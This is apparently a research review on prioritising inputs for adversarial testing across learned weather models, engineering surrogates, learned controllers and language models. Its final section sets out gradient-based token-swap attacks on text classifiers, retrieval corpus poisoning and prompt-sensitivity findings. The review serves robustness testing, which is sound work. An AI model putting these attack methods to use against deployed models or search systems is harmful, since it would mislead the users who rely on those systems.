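Learned weather models are a natural place to test the growth scores that meteorologists developed. The main studies measure which perturbations grow in these models and how far an attacker can change a forecast. None ranks starting states by a score and attacks them in that order. Most compare different perturbations of the same state, or different models, so they provide only indirect evidence for ranking starting states.

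### Random noise shrinks in Pangu-Weather

Winkler and Denhard computed Arnoldi singular vectors for Pangu-Weather, Huawei's learned weather model. They used the version that predicts 24 hours ahead in a single step and started it from each day's weather between December 2024 and February 2025. They perturbed temperatures and winds north of 35 degrees with either random noise or singular vectors.

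The noise shrank sharply in the first step and took about four days to regain its original size, while the singular vectors grew from the start. Winkler and Denhard think the noise shrinks because the network's middle layers hold far fewer numbers than its input weather maps and so filter out unpredictable detail. Within two days, the remaining noise had developed patterns similar to the singular vectors.

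Stability under random noise is therefore weak evidence of robustness, as it is for image classifiers. Even a deliberate search finds mostly harmless directions. On one January day, fewer than a third of the 96 singular vectors had a growth factor above one.

These results compare directions, not starting states. The daily runs produced a largest growth factor for each of 90 days, which could be used to rank the days. But Winkler and Denhard report growth averaged over the three months, and they did not test whether forecasts from high-growth days were easier to make fail.

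Gradient searches can also find much more extreme cases than ordinary sampling does. *Constructing Extreme Heatwave Storylines with Differentiable Climate Models* (2025) used gradients to search for a more intense version of a heatwave in NeuralGCM, which combines physical equations with neural networks. The resulting heatwave was 3.7°C hotter than the extreme temperatures in 75 ordinary runs.

### Small changes that produce false forecasts in GenCast

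In *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting*, Imgrund, Eisenhofer and Rieck (2025) attacked GenCast, a Google model that produces a range of possible forecasts. They paired each of 100 large cities with a random time in 2022. For each pair, they altered the weather data from two days earlier so that GenCast would predict extreme wind, heat or rain in the city.

They measured each perturbation by how much it added to the error already present in the data, up to a limit of 0.25%:

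| Forecast variable | Added noise at which the average forecast became extreme | Average change at the 0.25% limit |
|---|---|---|
| Wind speed | About 0.08% | 30.7 metres per second |
| Temperature | About 0.08% | 24.6°C |
| Rain or snow over 12 hours | Under 0.05% | 221 mm |

The percentages probably make the perturbations look smaller than they are. The squares of independent errors add, so raising the total noise by 0.08% requires a perturbation about 4% as large as that noise. This is still small for a change that can create a false heatwave. In three case studies of real events, the attack also hid or moved extreme weather, including the landfall of Hurricane Katrina near New Orleans.

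The paper gives average changes instead of success rates, so it is unclear how many of the 100 cities crossed the threshold at each noise level. It also has no comparison with random noise, only with two earlier attacks on other models of the same general type. Neither earlier attack made the average wind or rain forecast extreme within the limit, and only one did so for temperature.

Cities farther from the equator needed more added noise on average. The trend was statistically significant, but Imgrund and colleagues consider its practical effect modest. They suspect the uneven spacing of the model's grid causes it. Because each city was attacked on only one date, a difference between two cities could also come from the weather on those dates. Attacking the same city on many dates would separate the effect of location from the effect of weather, and the noise needed on each date could then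 serve as a reference label for checking a score.

### Attacks on FourCastNet and the choice of norm

In *Forecasting Fails*, Arif, Chen and colleagues (2025) attacked FourCastNet, an older learned weather model. They tried to make its 24-hour forecast resemble the weather four days after the day being forecast. One attack changed only surface temperatures, anywhere in the world, and another changed only those around South America.

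Whether these attacks are smaller than random noise that FourCastNet tolerates depends on the norm. In the Euclidean norm, which measures total size, the worldwide perturbation was 0.565 times as large as the noise and the regional one 0.105 times as large. But the noise covers all 20 weather variables at every grid point, while the attacks concentrate on one variable. Averaged over only the values that it changes, the worldwide perturbation is about 2.5 times as large as the noise, and the regional one about twice as large.

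The evidence that FourCastNet tolerates the noise is also limited. It comes from the average of many noisy forecasts, which can stay close to the original forecast even if the individual ones do not.

Arif and colleagues show that targeted changes can alter FourCastNet's forecasts. Their regional attack changed the forecast for South America but did not reproduce the intended temperatures. They give no success rate, and because they do not compare dates, the study provides no evidence about which starting states to test first.

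### How much sensitivity varies between starting states

Ranking starting states is worthwhile only if their sensitivities differ. *Optimizing Geoengineering Interventions Using Differentiable Climate Models* (2026) compared gradients from twelve starting states in a climate model. Each gradient had five components, one for the intervention's strength in each of five bands. The components typically varied between starting states by 9% to 23% of their average over 7 days and by 18% to 40% over 14 days.

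The gradient's direction also depended more on the starting weather as time went on. A single gradient was 5.5 degrees from the average direction at 7 days and 41 degrees at 28 days.

Those gradients measure sensitivity to an outside influence, and sensitivity to the starting state may vary much more. In Lorenz's 28-variable atmosphere model, the largest four-day growth factor varied by a factor of 34 between starting states. As with gradient norms, a tester can first check this spread on a small sample.

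### Sensitive in the atmosphere but not in the model

A learned model can respond to a small change much as the atmosphere would. Baño-Medina and colleagues (2025) computed how cyclone Xynthia's development depended on its starting conditions. According to *Constructing Extreme Heatwave Storylines with Differentiable Climate Models*, the learned model's gradients over 36 hours closely resembled those of a physical model. *Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model* (2023) gave Pangu-Weather four standard local disturbances and found that they evolved realistically.

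Very small errors are a known exception. In physical weather models, they grow extremely fast, starting at the scale of storms and spreading to larger weather systems. Reducing the starting error further therefore adds little forecasting time, which is the butterfly effect in its strict sense. Selz and Craig (2023) found that Pangu-Weather did not reproduce this effect, since errors grew at the same rate however small they were. In a 2026 follow-up, they found that the effect was also missing from learned models with very different designs, and suggested that the training data were responsible.

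Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, tested that explanation, arguing that the data leave out the small, fast processes through which errors first grow. They trained networks of the same design on a simplified atmosphere with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. Networks trained on only the slow variables, sampled at widely spaced times, forecast well but missed the rapid error growth. Networks trained on the full data reproduced that growth, but their forecasts were about seven times worse.

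The network trained on slow variables alone had a Lyapunov exponent about an eighth of the true value. In the time that network takes to double a tiny error, the real system would multiply it by about 2⁸, or 256. A starting state that is highly sensitive in the atmosphere can therefore look stable in the model.

Pangu-Weather shows a similar trade-off. When Hassanzadeh and colleagues ran the version with one-hour steps, tiny errors grew quickly, but its forecasts stayed useful for only 2.0 days, compared with 9.3 days for the 24-hour version. The two versions could give the same starting state very different growth scores, so a tester needs to score the version people will use.

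### Sensitive in the model but not in the atmosphere

The rapid growth in the one-hour version may not be physical either, and Hassanzadeh and colleagues do not claim that it is the real butterfly effect. In physical models, the largest early growth occurs where it is raining, but in the one-hour version it sometimes occurred elsewhere. The one-hour version also ended up with more variation at the smallest scales than the weather data contain.

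A learned model can also depend on inputs that should not matter. *Forecast error diagnostics in neural weather models* (2025) cites a model by Rasp and Thuerey (2021) whose temperature predictions depended on an implausibly wide surrounding area. A change at the edge of that area could alter the predicted temperature even though it should not affect the real one.

Vonich and Hakim measured how much of one model's sensitivity carries over to another. They used gradients to find changes to the starting state that made GraphCast's forecasts more accurate. An attack would use the same kind of search to make forecasts worse. Across 732 starting times, the changes reduced GraphCast's ten-day error by 86% on average. When they started Pangu-Weather from the same altered states, the average improvement never exceeded 21%. Corrections to real errors in the weather data should have helped both models,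 so much of the gain was probably specific to GraphCast.

In *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, they repeated the search on 36 dates and kept a change to the starting state only if it improved both models' forecasts. They also let the search adjust GraphCast's weights. The table shows how much the changes to the starting state reduced the error on their own:

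| Search | Improvement in GraphCast | Improvement in Pangu-Weather |
|---|---|---|
| Changes only had to help GraphCast | 79% | 14% |
| Changes had to help both models | 31% | 21% |

The results are also relevant to how far ahead the weather can be predicted. In *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (2025), optimised starting states gave GraphCast useful skill for up to 27.5 days, about twice the supposed limit for predicting the atmosphere. Vonich and Hakim now say they are less certain how to interpret that result, because the optimisation may have fitted each forecast too closely.

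The purpose of the test determines whether the model's sensitivity or the real atmosphere's matters. A false hurricane warning is harmful whether or not the real atmosphere would have responded the same way, so a red-teamer should rank starting states by the sensitivity of the model under test. A forecaster who wants to know which days are hard to predict needs the atmosphere's sensitivity, and a learned model's score may be misleading.

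After a successful attack, the tester can run a physical model from the altered state to help find the cause of the error. If the physical model also predicts the false storm, the altered data would probably mislead any good model. If it does not, the learned model is the more likely cause. Neither Imgrund and colleagues nor Arif and colleagues report making this comparison. Using a second learned model instead of a physical one provides weaker evidence, because GraphCast and Pangu-Weather were trained on the same weather record and may share its errors.

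### Concentrated sensitivity in heat-exchanger models

Engineers also train networks as surrogates, fast replacements for slow physical simulations. In *Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Neural Operator Digital Twins*, Roy, Kobayashi and colleagues (2026) attacked four surrogates of a heat exchanger. Each was a neural operator, a network that predicts a whole field, such as the pressure throughout the device. The surrogates took 102 inputs: the speed and temperature of the incoming fluid, and the heat entering at 100 points along the wall. All four had average errors of about 1.3% to 1.5% on ordinary test cases.

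The attack could replace up to ten of the 102 numbers with other values from the normal operating range. It succeeded if the predicted fields changed by more than 30%.

To explain which surrogates were vulnerable, Roy and colleagues defined the effective perturbation dimension. Let sᵢ be the length of column i of the Jacobian, which measures how strongly the whole output responds to number i. Then

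d = (s₁ + … + s₁₀₂)² / (s₁² + … + s₁₀₂²).

If the output responds to only one number, d is 1. If it responds equally to all 102, d is 102. If two sensitivities are 3 and 1 and the rest are zero, d is 16/10, or 1.6. A low d suggests that an attacker needs to change only a few numbers.

The table compares d and the average sensitivity with the attack's success rate on 310 test cases:

| Surrogate | d | Average sensitivity | Success, one number changed | Success, three changed | Success, ten changed |
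|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| POD-DeepONet | 1.02 | 0.0003 | 24.5% | 25.2% | 29.6% |
| S-DeepONet | 4.35 | 0.0008 | 17.1% | 94.5% | 100% |
| NOMAD | 31.3 | 0.0022 | 8.6% | 22.6% | 62.3% |
| MIMONet | 31.9 | 0.0023 | 9.4% | 13.1% | 36.1% |

POD-DeepONet has the most concentrated sensitivity and was the easiest model to attack by changing a single input value. When three or more values were changed, S-DeepONet was far more vulnerable. Roy and colleagues attribute this to POD-DeepONet's small overall sensitivity and to the way it builds each predicted field from 32 fixed patterns, which limits how far the prediction can move. The second explanation is less convincing, because the largest change was 37.0% for POD-DeepONet and only 38.3% for MIMONet, which has no such restriction.

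A rough calculation suggests that concentration and size together explain most of the pattern. Suppose each surrogate has d equally sensitive numbers whose effects add up. Changing k of them then captures k/d of the total sensitivity, up to a maximum of 1. For k = 3, this gives 0.056 for S-DeepONet, 0.031 for POD-DeepONet and about 0.022 for each of the others. For k = 10, it gives 0.082 for S-DeepONet, about 0.07 for NOMAD and MIMONet, and 0.031 for POD-DeepONet.

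The estimate matches the observed order for one, three and ten numbers, except that it cannot separate NOMAD from MIMONet. With only four surrogates, the match could be partly luck.

Roy and colleagues compared surrogates, averaging d over 50 test cases. They do not report whether the cases with lower d were easier to attack. A tester could check this by calculating d and the total sensitivity for each case.

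### Gradient-free search and gradient search

The success rates above come from a gradient-free search, which keeps a population of candidate changes and repeatedly recombines the better ones. Roy and colleagues also compared it with PGD. In this comparison, the success rates for the gradient-free search differ somewhat from the main results:

| Surrogate | PGD, three numbers | Gradient-free, three numbers | PGD, ten numbers | Gradient-free, ten numbers |
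|---|---|---|---|---|
| POD-DeepONet | 0% | 34% | 6% | 34% |
| S-DeepONet | 6% | 94% | 44% | 100% |
| NOMAD | 30% | 22% | 82% | 66% |
| MIMONet | 10% | 16% | 36% | 36% |

Roy and colleagues attribute PGD's poor results on the two DeepONets to uninformative gradients. Some evidence supports this, since PGD's success on POD-DeepONet fell from 6% when it could change one number to 0% when it could change three, and the extra freedom should never make an attack less successful. But the comparison was unequal, because with three numbers the gradient-free search could run the model up to 18,000 times, while PGD took 100 steps from each start.

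Gradients can be useful for ranking inputs even when an attack that follows them fails. On S-DeepONet, the correlation between the model's sensitivity to an input value and how often the gradient-free attack changed that value was 0.99. The Jacobian therefore identified the right values to change, even though PGD rarely found a successful attack. The correlations were weaker for NOMAD (0.57) and MIMONet (0.50).

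Random changes within the same limits rarely succeeded. With three numbers changed, they succeeded on 1.0% of test cases for S-DeepONet, compared with 94.5% for the gradient-free search. Some of this gap is because random testing had only 50 tries per case, fewer than the search.

### When a large response is correct

Roy and colleagues compared the surrogate's prediction after each attack with its original prediction, not with the correct answer for the altered conditions. A real heat exchanger also behaves differently when fluid enters faster, so some of the successful attacks may have produced accurate predictions. On every surrogate except S-DeepONet, all the successful attacks that altered a single number changed the speed or temperature of the incoming fluid.

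The researchers also tested successful single-number changes from each surrogate on the other three. Changes found on S-DeepONet passed the 30% threshold in 83% of cases on that surrogate, but in only 2% to 6% on the others. All four surrogates model the same heat exchanger, so this sensitivity probably comes from S-DeepONet rather than from the device.

Changes found on MIMONet worked at least as often on the other surrogates (12.5% to 25%) as on MIMONet itself (12.5%), which would make sense if all four were responding to a real physical effect. But judging by the percentages, this comparison included only about eight attacks.

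Rerunning the physical simulation with the altered numbers would show which predictions were wrong. Each simulation took 45 to 90 minutes, which is too slow for ranking thousands of test cases but practical for checking a short list of successful attacks.

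## Choosing starting states for testing learned controllers

A learned controller, or policy, is a neural network that steers a system such as a car or a robot. It takes the current state as input and picks an action, which changes the state it receives next. Its actions can therefore shrink or enlarge a small difference between two starting states.

Suppose a car's deviation from its lane grows by 20% per step without correction, and the controller subtracts k times the deviation at each step. Each step then multiplies the deviation by 1.2 − k. With k = 0.5, the factor is 0.7 and the deviation shrinks toward zero. With k = 2.5, the factor is −1.3, so the car swings from side to side and each swing is 30% wider than the last.

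A score therefore has to include the controller's reactions. If f(x, u) is one step of the system and u = π(x) is the controller's action, the Jacobian of that step is

∂f/∂x + (∂f/∂u)(∂π/∂x).

The tester multiplies these Jacobians over the run, as with any model that runs forward in time. *Emergence of Physical Intelligence via Controllable Information Production* (2026) distinguishes this closed-loop sensitivity from the open-loop kind, which holds the actions fixed and keeps only the first term. In the example, the open-loop value is 1.2 for both controllers, so the tester can't use it to tell the safe one from the dangerous one.

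### Falsification and trajectory sensitivity

Falsification means showing that some starting state leads to a run that violates a stated requirement. According to *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026), this is easier than proving that no such state exists, because the search doesn't have to be exhaustive. Falsification tools measure how far each run stays from a violation, for example by using the smallest gap between two cars, and look for starting states that make this distance negative.

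In *Systematic Simulation using Sensitivity Analysis*, Donzé and Maler (2007) use sensitivities to choose starting states. They simulate the system from a few starting states and compute, for each run, the Jacobian of the later state with respect to the starting state. Multiplying its norm by the spacing between starting states gives the approximate radius of a tube around the run that contains the neighbouring runs. The tester can skip the neighbourhood if the tube avoids the forbidden states, and otherwise adds more starting states there.

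In Donzé and Maler's example with 50 variables, one run was enough to show that the system was safe. When they moved the edge of the forbidden region by 0.1, they found a violation after 63 runs. The tube is exact for linear systems like this one. For nonlinear systems, its error grows with the square of the spacing, times an unknown constant, so a tube that avoids the forbidden region does not prove that a neighbourhood is safe, though it is a reason to test that neighbourhood later.

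*NeuralExplorer* (Goyal and Duggirala, 2020) trained a network to predict sensitivities from simulated runs, so the tester doesn't need the system's equations. It trained a second network to predict the inverse, which is how the starting state must change to move a later state by a given amount. *NExG* (Goyal, Dewaskar and Duggirala, 2022) improved the method by learning from runs that start close together. Its search repeatedly nudges the starting state to move the run towards the forbidden region, and reruns the simulator at intervals to correct accumulated errors.

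The learned method was compared with S-TaLiRo, a widely used falsification tool, on 20 systems with neural controllers. For one cruise controller, the learned method needed 15 runs on average, while S-TaLiRo used its full limit of 150 and on average still ended with a safe run. The learned method's average result was also safe on three systems.

These counts exclude the 440 simulated runs used to train the network for each system. For the cruise controller, the method saved 135 runs per search, so four searches would make up for the training runs. For the first system in the comparison, it saved only nine runs per search, so making up for them would take 49 searches.

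### A braking example

Suppose a controller takes one second to react to a stationary car ahead and then brakes at 5 m/s². If the controlled car starts d metres away at v metres per second, the smallest gap is d − v − v²/10. This gap shrinks by 1 metre for every metre taken off the starting distance, and by 1 + v/5 metres for every extra metre per second. If a tester can change the distance by up to ε metres and the speed by up to ε metres per second, the sensitivity is the sum of these two rates, 2 + v/5.

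The priority is the predicted smallest gap divided by this sensitivity, lowest first:

| Start | Speed (m/s) | Starting distance (m) | Smallest gap (m) | Sensitivity | Estimated smallest failing change | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 24 | 4 | 4 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| B | 30 | 126 | 6 | 8 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| C | 20 | 69 | 9 | 6 | 1.50 | 1.46 |

At ε = 0.8 only B crashes, because a small error in speed uses much more road at 30 m/s. Ranking by the smallest gap alone would put A first. The estimates are accurate here because the same formula applies throughout.

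### Saturated actuators, switches and contacts

Suppose a better controller reacts at once and brakes just hard enough to stop 5 metres short. The smallest gap is then 5 metres for every nearby starting state, so the sensitivity is zero and the score ranks these states last. But the brakes can't slow the car by more than 8 m/s². A car that starts 31 metres away at 20 m/s needs 7.7 m/s². If it starts 1 metre closer and 1 m/s faster, the brakes reach their limit and the smallest gap drops to 2.4 metres. If it starts about 1.7 metres closer and 1.7 m/s faster than in the original state, it crashes.

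Once an actuator reaches its limit, changes in the state no longer change its output, so the feedback loop stops correcting for them. A test run with the starting state changed by about ε reveals this, as it did for networks with ReLU units, while the derivative at the original starting state does not.

Switches cause a different error. Suppose a vehicle travels at 2 m/s until it crosses a line and at 6 m/s afterwards. A vehicle that starts 0.1 metres ahead crosses 0.05 seconds earlier and gains another 0.2 metres in that time, so its lead triples. Donzé and Maler give the general rule for this jump:

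s⁺ = s⁻ + (f₂ − f₁)(∇g·s⁻)/(∇g·f₁).

Here s⁻ and s⁺ are the sensitivities before and after the switch, f₁ and f₂ are the rates of change before and after it, and g is a function that equals zero at the switch. For the vehicle, the sensitivity becomes 1 + 4 × 1/2 = 3.

Automatic differentiation can miss the jump. A simulator with fixed time steps adds the same distance at each step on a given side of the line, so the computed derivative stays at 1. Estimating the derivative by running the simulator from two starts 0.1 metres apart gives about 3.

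The rule fails when a run only grazes the switching surface, because the denominator is zero there. For example, a robot's foot may just touch the ground from one starting state but miss it from a nearby one. The rule also assumes that the state changes continuously, but a hard impact changes a velocity almost instantly.

Contacts can make even the test result unreliable. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (2026) audited contact errors in simulated robot benchmarks and replayed recorded episodes from the same random seeds. In two sets of replays of a can-in-basket task, 16 of the 24 listed episodes switched between success and failure. A tester who sees such switches should run each starting state several times before using the outcome as a reference label.

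Gradients can be less helpful when a controller relies on cameras. In *RADIUM*, Dawson, Parashar and Fan (2024) used simulated failures to repair controllers, with and without gradients. Gradients made repairs more reliable in tasks without cameras. In tasks with cameras, an existing gradient method did no better than one without gradients, possibly because objects hiding one another made the gradients erratic. A gradient method that could reject large steps caused by bad gradients did better on some of these tasks.

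### Lyapunov exponents of trained policies

Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error to earn a numerical reward. Young and Pugeault (2024), in *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured how fast tiny changes in the state grow under such policies in seven simulated tasks. They changed the state by 0.0001 and tracked the effect for 1,000 steps, rescaling the difference every ten steps to keep it small. With a controller that took no action, the largest Lyapunov exponent, which measures this growth rate, was zero in every task, so the growth came from the trained policies.

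Two of the three training algorithms, SAC and TD3, produced policies that damped errors in simple tasks such as balancing a pole. All three produced policies that amplified errors in walking and running tasks. For one walker, changing the starting angle of the torso by 0.0005 degrees made the runs diverge after about 50 steps and substantially changed the total reward.

In a second study, Young and Pugeault (2026), in *GIFT*, trained policies further to stay close to their own best run. The table combines results from the two papers, with rewards out of a possible 1,000:

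| Task | Training algorithm | Reward | Exponent per step | Steps for an error to double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pole balancing | Dreamer V3 | 979 | 0.025 | 28 |
| Walker, standing | Dreamer V3 | 973 | 0.169 | 4 |
| Cheetah, running | Dreamer V3 | 738 | 0.034 | 21 |
| Humanoid, walking | SAC | 920 | 0.192 | 4 |
| Humanoid, walking | SAC with further training | 940 | 0.003 | 200 |
| Humanoid, walking | PPO | 28 | 0.012 | 59 |

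The exponent predicts failure poorly in these results. The standing walker earned almost the full reward even though errors doubled every four steps. The PPO humanoid barely walked, yet its exponent was low, perhaps because a robot that has fallen over ends up in much the same position regardless of its exact starting state.

Both papers average the exponent over starting states, 20 in the first and 100 in the second, and neither uses it to rank them. A 1,000-step exponent may be unsuitable for ranking because it mostly measures the gait the robot settles into, so starts that lead to the same gait get similar values. A tester should measure growth only over the period in which a failure could occur. The tester also has to recompute the score after retraining, since *Physics-Informed Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) lists the policy, damping and the degree of actuation among the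 factors that determine the exponent.

### Learning from the failures of weaker agents

The main alternative, which needs no derivatives, is to train a network to predict the probability of failure from the starting conditions, as Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) did in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*. A well-trained agent fails too rarely to provide enough examples. Their humanoid failed about once in 110,000 episodes, after only 300,000 episodes of training. They therefore used records from earlier in training, when the agent failed more often, and gave the network each record's stage of training as an input.

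To find a failure, they draw many random starting conditions, run the agent from the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeat with a new draw. The table gives the median for five agents in each task:

| Task | Episodes to first failure, random starts | Episodes, predicted starts | Time, random starts | Time, predicted starts, including training the predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated driving | 1,000 | 5 | 2.7 hours | 6 minutes |
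| Humanoid standing | 110,000 | 33 | 77 hours | 76 minutes |

The time savings, 27-fold and 61-fold, are large but much smaller than the savings in episodes. A simpler method, rerunning the starts that had failed during training, needed a median of 10,000 episodes on the humanoid. For one of the five humanoids, none of those starts failed any more. The predictor had therefore learned something more general than a list of past failures.

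The method assumes that the final agent's failures are related to those of its earlier versions. Uesato and colleagues illustrate this with a failure probability that multiplies the difficulty of the start by the weakness of the agent. An error in estimating the agent's weakness changes every prediction by the same factor, so the ranking of starts stays the same. But if training removes the old weaknesses and creates new ones, the predictor will rank the wrong starts highest.

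Biagiola and Tonella (2023), in *Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models*, also leave out the earliest failures, because an untrained agent acts almost at random and fails wherever it starts. Their predictors were weak by ordinary standards. In a parking task, the predictor identified 17% of the failures in held-out training records, and 24% of the starts it flagged were failures. Such a predictor can still be useful to a tester who runs only the highest-ranked starts.

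One method altered starting states step by step to raise the predicted risk of failure, rather than choosing from random starts. It found 50% more failures than the method of Uesato and colleagues across parking, humanoid and driving tasks. If training produced very few failures, it predicted how close each episode came to failing, using measures such as how far the car strayed from the centre of the track.

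### Robot and driving tests in 2025 and 2026

Recent methods often replace a slow simulator with a learned one. *Optimal Control-Based Falsification of Learnt Dynamics via Neural ODEs and Symbolic Regression* (2026) searches a learned model for violations and then checks them on the original system. The paper notes that the model with the smallest error at individual points isn't always the most accurate over a whole run.

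Such a model can also omit failures entirely. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) rebuilt a simulator of a four-legged robot from 10,000 recorded rows of data that contained no falls. Policies trained in the rebuilt simulators fell in at most 0.2% of episodes there, but in all 80 episodes in a physics simulator. A tester who used such a model to score starting states would find almost none that led to a fall.

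Physics simulators can also underestimate failure rates. A driving policy that Dawson and colleagues tested on a small car failed in 25% of 20 real trials, compared with 4.4% of 1,000 simulated ones.

*ROBOGATE* (2026) concentrates its second round of tests around the boundary between success and failure in order to map all of it. This suits an engineer who wants to know which combinations of conditions, such as friction and mass, are dangerous.

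Two methods learn to recognise failure from successful runs alone. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) combines the policy's uncertainty about its actions with a measure of how unfamiliar its observations are. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (2025) reports accurate detection. Both methods flag failures during a run, which is too late to help choose a starting state. The unfamiliarity measure could be computed from the first observation and used to score starting states, but it would miss those that look ordinary and lead to failure later.

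### Which comparisons used equal budgets

| Comparison | What was equal | What the count leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Uesato and colleagues: predicted starts against random starts | The agents under test | Training records used by the predictor |
| Biagiola and Tonella: altered starts against the best of many random starts | 100 starts and the same search time per start | Training records, which both methods used |
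| Goyal and colleagues: learned sensitivity against S-TaLiRo | Number of repeated searches | 440 training runs, and a limit of 50 runs against 100 or 150 |
| Dawson and colleagues: with gradients against without | Number of samples | Extra time for gradients, up to 4.7 times as long per run |

Biagiola and Tonella's comparison is the fairest of the four, but both methods it compares use a learned failure predictor. None of these studies compares such a predictor with a trajectory-sensitivity score on the same controller. For a developer who already has the training records, the predictor has stronger evidence. An outside tester without those records can compute the distance to failure divided by its sensitivity, using a few extra simulator runs per starting state if derivatives are unavailable.

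## Ranking prompts and text inputs for language models

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The smallest possible edit adds, removes or replaces a whole token, so text can't be changed slightly the way a pixel's brightness can. The model converts each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. Gradients can be computed with respect to these numbers, but almost no point near an embedding corresponds to a token.

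The perturbation limit for text is usually a number of edits, and the tester needs another rule to ensure that the edits don't change the correct answer. Replacing "good" with "bad" in a film review, for example, should change a classifier's output. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) shows how much that rule matters. Changing up to 10% of an article's characters fooled a news classifier on more than 90% of articles, while human readers' accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. For a film-review classifier that reads whole words, only swaps between similar words of the same part of speech were allowed, and 41 attacks succeeded, or 2% of the correctly classified reviews. Ranking the inputs would add little for the news classifier but could save a lot of work for the film-review classifier.

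### Estimating the effect of a token swap

Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the embedding at one position in the text. If token a has embedding e_a and token b has embedding e_b, replacing a with b moves the input by e_b − e_a. To first order, the loss changes by

g · (e_b − e_a).

Ebrahimi and colleagues derived this using one-hot vectors, which have a 1 at the token's position in the vocabulary and 0 everywhere else. Multiplying a one-hot vector by the embedding table gives that token's embedding, so the one-hot and embedding forms are equivalent.

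One forward and one backward pass give the gradient g at every position, and simple multiplication then estimates the effect of swapping in any token from the vocabulary. A 30-token text with a vocabulary of 32,500 has about 975,000 possible single swaps, and measuring them all exactly would take a forward pass for each.

For ranking, the gap between two logits is again a better choice than the loss. Suppose embeddings have two dimensions, and the gap depends on one token's embedding (x₁, x₂) as x₁² − 2x₂ + 2. The token "film" is at (1, 1), where the gap is 1 and its gradient is (2, −2). The table shows three possible replacements:

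| Replacement | Embedding | Estimated change in gap | True change in gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| "movie" | (0.8, 1.1) | −0.6 | −0.56 |
| "show" | (1, 1.6) | −1.2 | −1.2 |
| "picture" | (−1, 1) | −4 | 0 |

The estimate is good for "movie" and exact for "show", which is the only swap that changes the decision. But it ranks "picture" first, and that swap has no effect. The gap falls on the way to "picture" and then rises to its starting value. An attack on an image could stop halfway, but a text attack can't because no token lies at that point.

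If the test allows k swaps, the tester can score a text by finding the largest estimated fall in the gap at each position, adding up the k largest falls and subtracting the total from the gap. The tester then starts with the texts that have the lowest scores. This score assumes that the swaps don't affect one another. Ebrahimi and colleagues avoid that assumption in their attack by recomputing the gradient after each swap. Running the model on the few most promising swaps would also catch errors like the one for "picture".

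### How often the estimate finds the best swap

Even similar tokens can have embeddings that are far apart. Ebrahimi and colleagues required a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 between the old and new words. At a similarity of 0.8, two embeddings of equal length are 63% of that length apart. For comparison, Johnson and Rim's linearised perturbations matched short attacks only up to about 2% of the input's length.

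*Corpus Poisoning via Approximate Greedy Gradient Descent* (Su, Nakov and Cardie, 2024) compared the estimated and true order of token swaps for models that match search queries to documents. The gradient identified the best swap 9% of the time and one of the ten best 58% of the time. A random choice from tens of thousands of tokens would be in the top ten far less than 1% of the time, so the estimate contains information about the true order.

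The gradient is less helpful for choosing among the top candidates. In *ADAPT*, Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026) searched for text that strongly activates particular internal features of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. They sampled swaps from the 1,024 that the gradient ranked highest at a position. The swaps that improved the text were spread almost evenly across these ranks, although the top ranks contributed a disproportionate share of the total gain.

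When they instead sampled tokens to which the model assigned high probability, some of the useful swaps were near the bottom of the gradient's ranking. These were mostly punctuation and formatting tokens. A tester who relies on the gradient estimate could therefore miss some of the changes least likely to alter a prompt's meaning.

Linearisation can be much more accurate when a change is gradual. *Every Token Leaves a Ripple in the Stream of Thought* (2026) shrank one token's internal state at a single layer by a chosen fraction and measured the effect on the answer's log-probability. Across eight maths solutions, the median effect was within about 10% of the first-order prediction. That median covers only the most influential states, and individual errors may be larger, but the result suggests that much of the error in linear predictions of swaps comes from the size of the change.

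*Uncertainty Localization in LLM Reasoning via Embedding Perturbations* (2026) adds random noise to the embeddings and records how much each output token's probability varies, which doesn't require derivatives. The tester can choose the size of the noise, but most of the noisy inputs don't correspond to any real text.

Token gradients can mislead testers, as masked gradients can in image models. *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable* (2020) altered a film-review classifier so that its gradients pointed to an unimportant word. HotFlip changed the original model's decision on 31.7% of reviews with one swap, but needed two swaps to reach a similar share on the altered model. As with images, the tester should compare predicted and actual changes for a sample of swaps before trusting the estimate.

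### Sensitive models and rigid graders

Testers of chat models usually reword a whole prompt instead of swapping single tokens. Prompt sensitivity is how much the output changes when the prompt's wording or layout changes but its meaning stays the same. *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) found that changing only the separator between the worked examples in a prompt can shift accuracy by 30 percentage points. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites a gap of 45 points between the best and worst wordings for the 2023 model Llama-2-70B-chat.

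Some of this variation comes from the grading. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, gave Gemma-2 science questions using 12 prompt templates. The standard deviation of its accuracy across templates was 0.28 when they graded it by the probabilities it gave to the answer options, but 0.005 when a second language model judged its written answers. A tester who uses a rigid grader may therefore give high priority to prompts that the model answers correctly but in an unexpected format.

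Individual answers can vary even when average accuracy is steady, because gains on some questions can cancel losses on others, so there may still be plenty to rank. Hua and colleagues also had people grade answers to 300 questions from six collections. Only 73% of the questions were consistently right or consistently wrong across all 12 templates, and the figure was 52% for GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

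### Predicting which wordings will fail

*When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare*, a 2026 paper on medical prompts, reviews earlier findings that models are more stable when they are more confident but that the worst wordings are often unpredictable.

In *Benchmarking Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models*, Razavi, Soltangheis and colleagues (2025) tried to predict from a prompt whether a language model would answer it correctly. They used language models to help write nine rewordings of each of 11,469 questions, then recorded which versions the models answered correctly. On trivia questions, the best prediction method was right 66% of the time. Models' predictions of their own success were right only 47% to 52% of the time, and one model nearly always predicted that it would succeed.

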